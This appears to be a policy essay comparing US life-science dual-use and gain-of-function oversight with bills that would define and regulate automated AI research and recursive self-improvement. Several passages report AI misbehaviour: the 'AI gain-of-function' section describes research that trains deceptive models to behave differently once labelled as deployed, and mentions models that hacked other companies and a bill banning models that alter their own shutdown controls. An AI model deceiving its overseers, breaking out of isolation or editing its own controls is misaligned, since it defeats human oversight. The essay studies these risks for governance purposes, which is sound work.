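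The proposal that comes closest to covering AI research itself is *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Anderson-Samways and Acharya studied the Federal Select Agent Program, which registers and inspects American laboratories that hold listed pathogens and toxins. They see it as a precedent for licensing the development of high-risk AI, because a model could be stolen, or become dangerous, before its release. The programme suspended or revoked ten registrations between 2003 and 2016, when about 300 institutions were registered. Anderson-Samways and Acharya think it has probably made the country safer, because no national rules covered these pathogens and toxins before it existed.

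Licensing can delay research, though. One laboratory official told them that a colleague faced a year's wait to register. They also doubt that anyone can predict a model's abilities well enough to judge the risk in advance, and suggest that regulators may sometimes have to slow or pause development instead. Their licence would at least apply during research, but it addresses the danger from what the model might be able to do. A company could hand all its research to AI without increasing that danger.

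### The "AI gain-of-function" debate

Some AI safety researchers create dangerous behaviour in AI models on purpose. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a research agenda from a team at Anthropic, proposes training deceptive models to learn how deception arises and which safety methods remove it. In one design, a label marks every input as either training or real use. Researchers put the model through ordinary safety training with the training label, then switch to the real-use label to see whether it pursues a different goal.

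Critics have compared this to making bird flu more transmissible in order to prepare for a pandemic. The agenda's main answer was that the models of the time, such as GPT-4, were too weak to do serious harm, and that researchers would only adjust existing models and would not release them. The first part of that answer is much weaker now. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the OpenAI models that hacked other companies in the summer of 2026 exploited a previously unknown software vulnerability. Nobody had trained those models to deceive, but they could clearly cause trouble outside the laboratory.

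A stronger defence is that AI companies are building more powerful models anyway, so a deliberately flawed model may give early warning of a problem that is coming. A virologist, by contrast, may create a pathogen that would otherwise never have existed.

Roberts's 2024 course project, *Analogous Risks and Lessons for AI Model Red Teaming*, compares gain-of-function research with red-teaming, an ordinary form of AI safety testing. Both look for dangers by producing them, but Roberts was struck that red-teaming attracted only praise while gain-of-function research was controversial and heavily regulated.

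By 2026, people with opposite views of virology were using the analogy to criticise AI companies. In the satire *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Rasmussen (2026) retells the companies' recent incidents as a series of virus leaks. She argues that virologists answer to institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules, while AI companies regulate themselves. Joe Borelli, a former Republican leader on the New York City Council, thinks the government funded gain-of-function research without adequate safeguards and fears a repeat with AI. In the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), he rejects a ban but wants companies to report AI incidents and federal rules on AI cyber threats to cover models that companies use only internally. Covering those models would bring the government closer to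 automated research than most of the academic proposals do.

AI safety frameworks usually mention automated research as one more ability to test for. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists AI research and development among potentially dangerous capabilities, next to hacking and knowledge of biological weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company document that defines "AI Self improvement" as the ability of a system to accelerate AI research. A test of that ability can't show how much of the company's research the model already does, or whether the staff still follow it. Defining AI gain-of-function work as giving a system abilities that nobody wants, as some people have suggested, doesn't help either, because the companies very much want models that are good at research.

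### Can anyone pick out the risky project beforehand?

Life-science review begins with a proposal. Lind, the tuberculosis researcher in the earlier example, could name her organism, what she would do to it and the bad result that might follow. Reviewers therefore know which experiment they are assessing, though they may still disagree about its danger. According to *Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern*, experts' estimates of the accident risk from the H5N1 experiments differed by several orders of magnitude.

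In automated AI R&D, a typical task is to speed up some code, repair a crashed training job or generate practice problems. Each looks like ordinary engineering, and a reviewer could approve thousands of them correctly and still miss that the research as a whole had become too fast to follow. It would make more sense to review which models do the research, what they may do without approval, and who understands the results. A few events can be identified in advance, such as the start of a large training run or the first use of a new model in research, and these could trigger a review, much as a grant application does in biology.

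### Is there a physical object to contain?

Select agents are dangerous to handle, even for someone who only wants to study them, so the rules focus on the material and require laboratories to keep inventories of their vials. For the same reason, the 2026 policy mostly does not restrict computer work until someone proposes to make the organism. AI research has no such later stage because all of the work is done on computers.

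A trained model is a file, so a thief can copy it without anything going missing. Companies can isolate their agents, although OpenAI's experience shows that isolation can fail. Even perfect isolation would only prevent escape and theft. The agents could still produce research faster than the staff could understand it. An overseer would therefore need to follow the agents' activity, for example through the computing power they use and the records they leave. This may be easier in AI than in biology. Anthropic already screens each action before an agent carries it out, while nobody has a comparable record of a biologist's work at the bench.

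### Is risky work a small share of all work?

Slow, individual review is practical in biology because few projects need it. Anderson-Samways and Acharya report that between January 2014 and December 2021, the select agent programme received 113 requests for experiments that might need special permission, or about 14 a year. Only 20 met the definition of experiments that need it, and officials refused eight of those. Nine of the 276 registered institutions, about 3%, were proposing or doing such work. These figures leave out risky experiments with unlisted agents, but the true share of biology that needs review would have to be many times larger to change this conclusion.

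At Anthropic, a rule requiring committee review of all AI-assisted work would cover nearly everything. A rule limited to work that Claude leads would have covered almost nothing in March 2026 but about a quarter of the work by August, so a committee set up in the spring would have been overwhelmed by the end of the summer. Most of the checking would have to be automatic or rely on samples, with people examining a small selection closely. Overall limits on the research could partly replace the individual approvals used in biology. However, there are far fewer frontier developers than laboratories with dangerous pathogens, so a regulator could spend much more time at each developer.

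### Do researchers publish?

The NSABB could examine the H5N1 studies because the scientists wanted to publish them. Journals are still a checkpoint, but an unreliable one. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*, the report of a September 2025 meeting with publishers and editors, describes author declarations and expert reviews, but also describes how definitions conflict and authors can publish elsewhere.

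A frontier developer can use a discovery in its next model without any editor seeing the work. Withholding details can protect people from the spread of dangerous knowledge, which is the concern of DURC policy, but with automated research it can make people less safe, because secrecy is itself one of the concerns.

Companies still have reasons not to publish everything. *The Singapore Consensus* notes that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities may be too sensitive to share, and Anderson-Samways and Acharya warn that developers could deliberately train a model to do badly on a public safety test. Requiring companies to report confidentially to a regulator would avoid both problems, though the public would then have to trust the regulator.

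### Is the analogy too weak to use?

The two fields differ on all four points, so a sceptic could reasonably abandon the comparison here. Grinbaum and Adomaitis respond to a simpler version of this objection, that pathogens occur in nature while people make AI, by pointing out that people also made the altered H5N1 strains. This is correct, but it doesn't resolve any of the four differences.

People may also use analogies to justify conclusions they had already reached. Anderson-Samways and Acharya acknowledge that some of their lessons are proposals that AI experts already had good reason to favour, and for which the pathogen programme happens to offer an interesting model.

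*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between AI and nuclear technology, offers the best reply to the objection that AI is unlike biology. It finds that critics of the nuclear analogy focus on the differences between the technologies and overlook how people use the analogy. Several of those uses don't require the two technologies to be alike. The same seems true of the analogy with biology. For two decades, officials have asked life-science researchers to judge their own work before anyone knows the results, and the problems with this approach have little to do with the biology itself.

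That reply supports borrowing some parts of life-science review but not others. Lind's attestation works only if she can classify her experiment in advance, so an AI company could not copy the form unchanged. But an engineer whose agents had started producing work he no longer understood would have as strong an incentive to overlook this as Lind would have to overlook a result that might end her study.

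## Deciding what the rules cover: the life-science record

Since 2012, American officials have used four tests to decide which biology research needs special review. Each new test was meant partly to cover work that the previous one had missed. The current test is the broadest, and most complaints about it are that it covers too much.

| Rule | Agents covered | What the work would do | How likely that must be |
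|---|---|---|---|
| DURC policies, 2012 and 2014 | 15 listed agents and toxins | Cause one of seven effects and give people something they could directly misuse | "Reasonably anticipated" |
| P3CO, 2017 | Any pathogen, if the enhanced version could start a pandemic | Create, transfer or use a pathogen that is both highly transmissible and highly virulent | "Likely" |
| 2024 policy | A new list (Category 1) and potential pandemic pathogens (Category 2) | Cause one of several specified outcomes | "Reasonably anticipated" |
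| 2026 policy | Any biological agent | Cause one of seven outcomes, with possible serious harm to society | "Substantial risk" for the ban, "could potentially result" for review |

### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The US government's 2012 *Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* counted a project as DURC only if it met three conditions. The project had to involve one of 15 named agents or toxins, such as anthrax, plague, Ebola, smallpox or highly pathogenic bird flu. It had to be work that "produces, aims to produce, or is reasonably anticipated to produce" one of seven effects, from making the agent more harmful to reconstructing an extinct one. And people had to be able to misapply the results directly, in a way that threatened serious and widespread harm.

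The first condition was easy to apply. A scientist knows whether her freezer contains plague bacteria, and any two universities would give the same answer. The other two conditions required judgement, but only the few laboratories that met the first had to consider them.

The drafters had chosen the 15 agents mainly for the risk of deliberate misuse, so the list could omit a pathogen that did great harm but made a poor weapon. It included no coronaviruses. It also left out tuberculosis, which kills more people than any other single infectious agent, as the activist and research organisation Treatment Action Group (2025) points out.

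On September 24, 2014, the government issued its policy for universities, which covered the same 15 agents and so still omitted coronaviruses. The funding pause followed just over three weeks later, and officials also asked researchers already doing such work on influenza, SARS or MERS viruses to stop, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. A laboratory could make the MERS virus more transmissible in September without federal DURC review, but officials wanted the same experiment halted in October.

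ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* acknowledges that research outside the list may also be DURC. Universities could extend their own reviews to such work, but the federal government did not oversee those reviews, so whether a MERS experiment was reviewed as DURC depended on the university.

### Highly transmissible and highly virulent

The 2017 framework, P3CO, defined what it covered by a pathogen's properties and origin rather than by a list. The U.S. Government's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) defined a potential pandemic pathogen as one that was both "likely highly transmissible", with wide and uncontrollable spread among people, and "likely highly virulent". Such a pathogen needed special review if someone had produced it by enhancing a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. Pathogens taken from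 nature didn't count as enhanced, however dangerous they were. Nor did pathogens modified for surveillance or for vaccine production, such as fast-growing vaccine strains.

The weak point was the requirement that a pathogen be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) note that COVID-19 has a low fatality rate compared with smallpox or Ebola, but spread so easily that it devastated the world. In its 2023 report, the NSABB found that this emphasis could cause reviewers to overlook dangerous work. A laboratory could start with a milder pathogen and make it considerably worse without falling under P3CO. The board recommended covering enhancements of any pathogen that could produce a pandemic threat, including a moderately virulent one. It also wanted to end the blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccine work.

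The bat coronavirus research in Wuhan shows another difficulty. In May 2016, EcoHealth, which held the NIH grant, reported that its Chinese collaborators had built chimeras, which combine parts of different viruses. It proposed testing how well these SARS-like chimeras infected cells and animals, and inserting pieces of bat viruses into the MERS virus. NIH staff flagged the plan, but a committee let it proceed, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. U.S. Right to Know bases its account on emails, but it is an advocacy group, so its interpretation deserves some caution.

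That decision came during the funding pause, before P3CO existed, but NIH reportedly concluded that P3CO didn't cover the research either. If nobody has seen a bat virus infect a person, it is hard to call it "likely" to spread uncontrollably among people. Finding out requires doing the experiment that reviewers are supposed to assess beforehand. In an article for Think Global Health, researchers who had examined about 7,000 publications criticized the older rules more generally for using subjective criteria that relied on predicting results. They also said some scientists couldn't tell whether the rules applied to them.

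### The two categories of 2024

The 2024 policy combined the two approaches. It also dropped the name "gain of function", which the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes as somewhat vague, in favor of "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential".

Category 1 kept the structure of the DURC rules. University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research* explains that a project had to involve a listed agent and be "reasonably anticipated" to have an outcome such as increased transmissibility or virulence. Category 2 replaced P3CO. According to UCLA's *Category 1 Research*, Category 2 included work that could reasonably be expected to result in a potential pandemic pathogen, even if the work didn't start with one. This partly closed the gap that the NSABB had found, because starting with a mild pathogen no longer excluded a project. Zimmer and Mueller note that the policy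 also considered threats to crops and livestock.

Nobody knows how well this would have worked, because the order to replace the policy came before the policy took effect. As written, though, its categories might have missed at least one kind of project. Some scientists worry about mirror life, meaning microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural organisms use. Huxiu reports that such microbes could in theory threaten all life on Earth, though scientists disagree about whether a ban is premature. Nobody has made one, so no list of known pathogens includes them. They might not resemble pandemic pathogens either, because they could cause harm without spreading from person to person.

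### Any agent, if the harm is serious enough

The 2026 policy drops the list and applies to all biological agents used in life-science research (UCLA, 2026). It also covers mirror organisms by name.

That group is very large, because the U.S. government counts any microorganism, or any component of one, that can harm a living thing, spoil food or water, damage equipment or materials, or degrade natural resources. A mould that ruins bread would qualify. The drafters also removed a limit. Under the 2012 wording, an experiment that disrupted immunity counted only if it was "without clinical or agricultural justification".

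Biologists routinely change the drug resistance or host range of microbes, so the seven outcomes alone would cover a great deal of ordinary research. The definition also requires that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences", and this condition now has to limit the scope of the rules, as the list once did.

The policy defines this phrase vaguely, as an event with "a substantially negative outcome" or substantially negative effects on areas such as public health, the economy or the environment. This replaces "significant" with "substantially" and gives no number of deaths, illnesses or dollars. One example is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. Another is a loss of trade in an agricultural commodity, which could be far less serious. Reviewers may also add up smaller effects in several sectors, including hunting and fishing. It is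 enough that the research "could" have such consequences, and the policy sets no minimum probability. A reviewer would quickly dismiss the bread mould but would find it harder to judge a study of how a wheat fungus becomes resistant to fungicides, because a resistant strain that escaped might well affect exports.

### Where review ends and the ban begins

The ban covers work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven outcomes, while work that only "could potentially result in" one can still receive funding after review. A project's funding can therefore depend on whether its risk is "substantial", a term the policy doesn't define.

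It does define a related phrase, saying that research "has the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". This excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The definition presumably sets the lower limit for review, though the defined phrase is not quite "could potentially result". Nothing sets the upper limit, so one agency could start the ban at a 10% chance and another at 60%, and neither would clearly be wrong.

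Lind's tuberculosis study shows how much room this leaves for interpretation. Suppose that one bacterium in 100 million carries a mutation that protects it from her new antibiotic. A flask of a billion bacteria would then contain about ten resistant ones before she added any drug. The drug would kill their competitors and the resistant bacteria would very probably take over, so a strict reviewer could classify her study as DGOF research. A lenient reviewer might reply that Lind did not confer resistance, since the mutants were already there. Or he might accept that she did, but doubt that a slow-spreading disease in a secure laboratory could do significant harm to society. I find nothing in the wording that rules out either reading.

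The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objects to this part of the policy, calling the distinction between DGOF and potential DGOF research "ambiguous as written." It also points out that the penalty for a violation is high. A researcher or institution can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

### A benefit test inside a ban

The policy's opening section describes research whose benefits do not outweigh its risks and which nobody should do "in any circumstance". But a footnote to the definition of DGOF research says that some research will contribute to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and treatments, and that this benefit "should be weighed against the potential negative societal consequences".

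The footnote could mean that a large enough benefit takes a project out of the forbidden category, so that the ban applies only to research that has already failed a comparison of risks and benefits. Or it may only be a reminder to take countermeasures seriously, without lifting the ban. The first reading fits the footnote's position better, since the footnote is attached to the definition itself, but the second fits the opening section better. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, told Science that the instructions for weighing risks and benefits were too broad and potentially confusing, according to a Chinese translation of the report republished by Huxiu.

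Under P3CO, officials first decided whether a project would involve an enhanced pathogen, and then separately decided whether the benefits justified the risks. A flat ban has no second step, so the 2026 policy includes the benefits in the first. This makes classification harder because, as Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) notes, the risks of such research are difficult to calculate and scientists disagree about its benefits. It also means that the researcher applying for the grant is the first to weigh the benefits against the risks.

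### Work done only on a computer

The policy largely doesn't restrict computational biology, even the use of software to design an entirely new organism, until someone proposes to make the organism. The policy is less clear about whether computational researchers must file paperwork. Its definition of life-science research includes bioinformatics, and everyone who applies for federal life-science funding must attest to the status of their project, so a biologist who works only on a computer may have to sign a negative attestation for work the policy doesn't prohibit.

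The drafters had heard arguments for going further. Zimmer and Mueller report that the NSABB was already discussing software that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster in 2022. In *Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research* (2023), a comment to OSTP, the think tank Institute for Progress asked the government to specify which computational tools were risky, such as algorithms that predict virulence, and to restrict public access to them. It argued that language models were letting many more people use biological design tools.

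The case for the exemption is that a design on a screen can't infect anyone. Somebody still has to make the organism, which gives reviewers a later chance to intervene. But they lose that chance if the person who makes it has no federal funding or works in another country. The drafters seem to have recognized that knowledge can be dangerous in itself, because they included information hazards among the harms to society, yet they exempted research that produces only information. They did not explain why. They may have worried, reasonably, that covering it would draw in too much of modern biology.

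### What the broad definition has cost

The suspensions of 2025 provide the clearest evidence about the effects of a broad definition. NIH (2025) announced that it would immediately apply the definitions in President Trump's executive order, and the 2026 policy keeps most of that wording. In July 2025, Treatment Action Group counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among more than 40 suspensions. The group campaigns for tuberculosis research, so it is not neutral, but its total is close to Science's later count of 40 projects.

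NIH had flagged 12 of those 22 awards under the drug-resistance outcome. According to Treatment Action Group, most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common techniques to find the genes that let the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. Some studies were meant to weaken the bacterium. The suspension of the antibody studies puzzled scientists even more, because those studies didn't use pathogens directly. A letter from NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, listed 172 more awards, on various subjects, for possible suspension.

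NIH and its critics largely agree on how so many projects ended up on the list. Staff at NIH's infectious-disease institute identified projects that might meet the definition, then removed those they considered safe. Memoli ordered the staff to submit the full list. Treatment Action Group, citing the Washington Post, says the order added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies. NIH defended the decision in a statement that appears in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, arguing that staff had "inappropriately" made a judgement that should have been left to the forthcoming policy.

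NIH has a point, since a short pause while officials write the rules can reasonably include doubtful cases, but this one has lasted more than a year. The episode also shows that the number of projects a broad definition affects depends heavily on how much judgement the people applying it may use. ASM complained in 2025 that early reports from researchers showed agencies acting on a scale "far broader than intended".

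These suspensions aren't a full test of the 2026 policy, which adds a route to funding for potential DGOF research. Some of the tuberculosis studies may resume through it. The fear now is that scientists will avoid the subject altogether. SEJ reports that Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said the policy was intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" involving infectious disease. She also pointed out that researchers may not be able to predict an experiment's results, which is why they run it.

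Gronvall's second point is stronger than her first. The intention is hard to prove, and nobody has yet measured a chilling effect, which would be difficult because it means counting proposals that scientists decided not to write. Critics have raised similar alarms before. Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction* describes virologists' warnings that the NSABB's 2023 plan would stop critical research, including vaccine development. It also claims that the 2025 order could be used to stop a high school biology class, which seems far-fetched for an order about federally funded research. Still, the penalties and unclear wording give a cautious scientist good reason to choose another topic.

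Marc Lipsitch's criticism carries particular weight because he has wanted stricter controls for years. He shares Gronvall's worry that uncertainty will hold back studies with almost no risk, but he also thinks the policy could be too permissive. This could happen without anyone breaking the rules. If agencies took "substantial risk" to mean near certainty, much of the research that the policy seems to ban would move into review. If researchers then decided that their own work was unlikely to harm society, some of it would avoid review too. The 2012 rules used a list that included plague, so researchers could not dispute whether it was listed.

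### The case for breadth, and its price

The government presents the wide scope as a way to focus on danger wherever it arises. In a statement quoted by VOA, Bhattacharya said the overwhelming majority of biomedical research brings enormous benefits, and the framework gives the highest scrutiny to research that could create "extraordinary biological risks".

The history of the earlier rules is a better argument. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes a consultant, Brenna Doran, who asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill. There were several gaps in scope: MERS in 2014, the Wuhan chimeras, and milder pathogens under P3CO. A list also can't include an organism that nobody has thought of yet. These problems explain why officials stopped trusting lists, though they don't show that the government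 needed to cover every microbe.

As a compromise, the Institute for Progress suggested in 2023 keeping a test based on outcomes but attaching numbers to it. Its model was Newcastle disease, a poultry infection. Under the select agent rules, the virus counts as virulent if it scores at least 0.7 on a standard test in day-old chicks, or if part of one of its proteins matches that of known virulent strains. Two laboratories can run that test and get the same answer, but they need the virus first, so the number is more useful for checking a finished experiment than for judging a proposal. For proposals, the institute suggested that NIH employ forecasters who would use the record of similar research to estimate the probability of a dangerous result, which would at least make reviewers state what they meant by "substantial".

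Guidance with worked examples, which the 2026 policy requires the agencies to provide, would also help. But researchers tend to treat examples as a complete list. If the guidance described ten forbidden experiments, many would check their proposals against those ten and assume an eleventh was safe. A list is clear at first but becomes less complete with every new pathogen or technique. A test based on outcomes can last much longer, but Lind has to guess how it applies before she knows what her experiment will produce.

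## Writing a definition of automated AI R&D

Nobody could list the dangerous experiments in AI research the way officials once listed plague and Ebola, because a risky project and a routine one can use the same model, code and chips. A bill on automated AI R&D has to describe the work instead. Since June 2026, members of Congress have introduced or announced at least four bills that try to do this. They define the work by one or more of five criteria: whether AI does research tasks, how much it does without people, what the model can do, how much faster progress becomes, and whether a model builds its own successor.

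### Research tasks, and the share done without people

The CSET workshop used the broadest definition. Toner and colleagues define AI R&D as "scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems", and automated AI R&D as "any use of AI that accelerates progress" in that work. AI R&D here includes collecting data, developing training procedures, making tools for models and manufacturing better chips, but not using AI to discover drugs. They chose not to separate AI that helps a researcher from AI that replaces one, because real projects mix the two.

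That definition suits a workshop, where the aim is to leave nothing out of the discussion, but it would have odd results in a law. An engineer would be doing automated AI R&D if she accepted one useful suggestion from a coding assistant, but not if the assistant wasted her time. Toner and colleagues mention a study in which AI slowed some developers down. A company would have to measure its productivity to find out whether the law applied. A drafter could fix this by asking only whether AI did some of the work, not whether it sped the work up.

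George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in August 2026. Under the bill, a developer that signed an agreement for federal evaluators to test a frontier model before its release would have to tell the government, on request, how far it had used AI "to facilitate or conduct research on or development of" that model. The word "facilitate" makes this definition almost as broad as "any use".

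The bill also contains a narrower measure, an estimate of how much of this happened "without human review". Rep. George Whitesides's office says in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that evaluators need to understand "who is actually training and improving these models". A definition based on the share of the work AI does addresses that need more directly, along with the fear that people will stop understanding the research, but the drafter has to choose what to count. In August 2026 Anthropic could truthfully have answered more than 90% (the research Claude collaborated on), 26% (the research it led) or zero (the measured work it did with full autonomy). The bill lets evaluators ask for any metric that a company already keeps "in the ordinary course of business", along with the method behind its estimate. This means little extra work for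 companies, but their answers may not be comparable.

The word "review" is a weak point too. An engineer who glances at a change for five seconds and approves it has arguably reviewed it, and Bodkin and colleagues complained that people can approve work they don't understand. A company that wanted a low figure could have someone click a button at the end of every task. The law could require reviewers to be able to explain what they approved, but then somebody would have to test whether they could.

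### What the model can do

A capability definition is based on what a model can do rather than the work it is used for. The bluntest example is in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying, even internally, any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), are the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. The bill broadly defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could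 lead to" superintelligence.

The meaning of "precursor" depends on the meaning of "superintelligence", which the sponsors have described in different ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill itself as covering systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. A system exactly as good as people would fit the summary's description but not the bill's. The bill also pauses work on "advanced AI", which Stan reports means systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. That threshold is far easier to check, but it applies equally to models that people built by hand.

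Reason argues that the first trait would outlaw systems the leading companies already build. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Because the definition uses "or", a model that automates research qualifies even if it doesn't greatly accelerate it. Reason opposes the bill, but its reading is fair. The sponsors could answer that automating "the process" means automating all of it, from the first idea to the finished model. By that standard, no model seems to have qualified in August, when none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. The wording supports either reading, so the definition could ban nothing for now or ban the main products of several companies. Casar has said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, which fits both readings.

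The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June, has a more careful definition and imposes a much lighter duty. A developer would have seven days to tell the Commerce Secretary about evidence that a model, "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability" to automate work on advanced AI or to speed it up materially. The bill's list of such work covers research, engineering and evaluation, as well as developing and improving the systems. The duty would apply only if the developer knows, or reasonably believes, that the consequences for national security or public safety could be serious, and only to models and developers that the Secretary designates. "Demonstrated" is an improvement on "capacity", since a company can hardly prove that its model lacks an ability nobody has tested.

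The phrase "when unprompted" is a problem because people prompt nearly every research agent, if only by giving it a task. Taken literally, the clause would apply to a model that began researching AI on its own initiative, which would be alarming but has little to do with Anthropic's 30,000 agents. Moran may have meant "without a tester's coaxing", since another clause in the bill excludes some behaviour that appears only because an evaluation was designed to elicit it. The phrase might also mean "without step-by-step guidance", which would cover most of the research that Claude leads. The Secretary could settle this without a new law, because the bill allows the Secretary to add further reportable capabilities by regulation.

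Even a well-written capability test is limited because it measures what a model can do rather than how it is used. A model that can run a research programme has the same ability when it helps someone plan a holiday, so the test can't show how much research the company has handed over to it. A developer might also automate much of its research with large numbers of weaker models, none of which would meet the definition alone.

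### How much faster progress becomes

Moran's bill also mentions speed, referring to uses of AI that "could significantly compress timelines" for more capable systems. In its analysis of the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, the Institute for Progress (IFP) asks whether pacing should apply to research "above a certain speed". A definition based on speed would be hard to evade by rearranging the work. For example, having someone click a button at the end of each task would make no difference unless it slowed the research down.

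But people can measure speed only after the research has happened, and they also have to work out what caused any acceleration. The acceleration of 2024, for instance, probably owed little to AI-run research. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on tasks with clear specifications at roughly double the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in R&D, Reason reports. This is stronger evidence than anything available in the summer that automation is already speeding up capabilities. However, it covers one company and one kind of task, and in August Epoch AI had seen no speed-up from automation on its broader index. Whether Anthropic met a speed definition in 2026 would depend on the month and the tasks measured.

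Researchers also can't apply such a definition to a single experiment. Before starting one, a researcher can say which model she will use and whether anyone will check its work, but not whether the experiment will speed up the whole field. Speed may be a good reason to impose a duty on a company, but it gives the people inside the company little idea of what they are allowed to do.

### A model that builds its successor

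Most people imagine the closed loop when they hear "recursive self-improvement", and it has attracted the most political interest. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a Human Control Over AI Act. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report, based on a summary Khanna shared, that the act would ban recursively self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. In June, Representative Brad Sherman filed an amendment in the U.S. House that listed "recursively self-improving AI", along with hacking and deception, as an indicator that an AI process has "ambition". This seems misplaced, since a model that improves its successor because an engineer told it to has not shown ambition.

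Casar wants a narrower law than the one he wrote with Sanders. He posted "Ban RSI" in early November, then told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority in the next Congress, perhaps with Republican support. Asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason notes that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in that bill, without a definition. As of early December 2026, no draft of the skinny bill seems to be public, so its scope is unknown.

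Whoever drafts the definition will have to decide what counts as a self-improvement loop. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, quotes OpenAI's account of how it made GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The research team used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for that release, and early versions of the model helped the team improve the training of later ones. This was already recursive self-improvement in a loose sense, but not in a strict one, because people ran the project and the model helped.

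A strict definition could say that a loop is closed when a model develops its successor, from the choice of method to the end of training, with no person making a decision that affects the result. This is reasonably clear, and it is close to the event that Jack Clark thinks likely by the end of 2028. However, a rule based on this definition would take effect only once the event it was meant to prepare for had arrived, and a company could avoid it by having a person make one such decision. A looser rule that counted any help from the current model would have applied to OpenAI's debugging.

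Another clause in Khanna's bill looks easier to apply. It would also ban models that autonomously change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. A company that keeps good logs could determine whether a model edited its own shutdown control, because that is a single event. But the clause would not cover most automated research, because an agent can design a better training method without changing any of its own controls.

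### The same nine cases under each definition

The table uses the simplest version of each definition. "Activity" means AI does any task that helps improve an AI system, and "share" means AI does most of the work without human review. "Capability" means the model could automate or greatly accelerate AI research. "Speed" means this particular use of AI noticeably speeds up AI progress, and "loop" means a model improves itself or builds its successor. The last column is a judgement about what a sensible rule would require.

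| Case | Activity | Share | Capability | Speed | Loop | What a rule should require |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Yes | No | Depends on the model | No | No | Nothing |
| Automated search for network designs | Yes | Yes | No | Sometimes | No | Nothing, unless an agent directs the search |
| Synthetic training data | Yes | Usually | Depends on the model | Sometimes | Partly | A record |
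| A model grading another model's training answers | Yes | Yes | Depends on the model | Sometimes | Partly | A record and spot checks |
| AI-written chip code | Yes | Depends on the checks | Depends on the model | If the gain is large | No | A record |
| A student using a coding agent | Yes | Often | Yes, if the agent is a strong one | No | No | Nothing |
| A thousand agents running experiments overnight | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably | Not by itself | Review |
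| A deployed model that keeps learning | Doubtful | Yes | Depends on the model | Rarely | Yes, taken literally | New safety tests, if it is a frontier model |
| Automated safety research | Yes | Often | Probably | Sometimes | Partly | The same as other research on that scale, but faster |

The activity definition applies to nearly every row, so it is a poor way to identify danger. For example, it covers code completion, where a tool suggests the next few lines as a programmer types, which is now standard across the industry.

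Automated network search shows why the share of unsupervised work isn't enough to define automated AI R&D either. A program generates many possible layouts for a neural network, trains a small version of each and keeps the best. Engineers were doing this years before they had chatbots. Nobody reviews each candidate, so the program does most of the work alone, but it can only search among options that people gave it. The case is different when a general-purpose agent writes the search, reads the results and decides what to look for next, as the thousand agents do on a larger scale.

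Grading deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the grader's scores determine which answers the next model learns to give. If the grader makes a consistent mistake, the next model can learn it. A grader can have this effect without being capable of research, so a definition based on capability could miss it. People can't read millions of graded answers, but they can check a sample. Synthetic data (text or practice tasks that one model writes to train another) raises a milder form of the same concern, because staff can inspect the data before training.

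"Chip code" can mean the design of a chip or the low-level programs that run on it. Toner and colleagues count hardware design as AI R&D when it helps improve AI. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act covers only research on or development of the frontier model under evaluation, so designing a better chip for many models would probably fall outside it, and most chip designers aren't frontier developers anyway.

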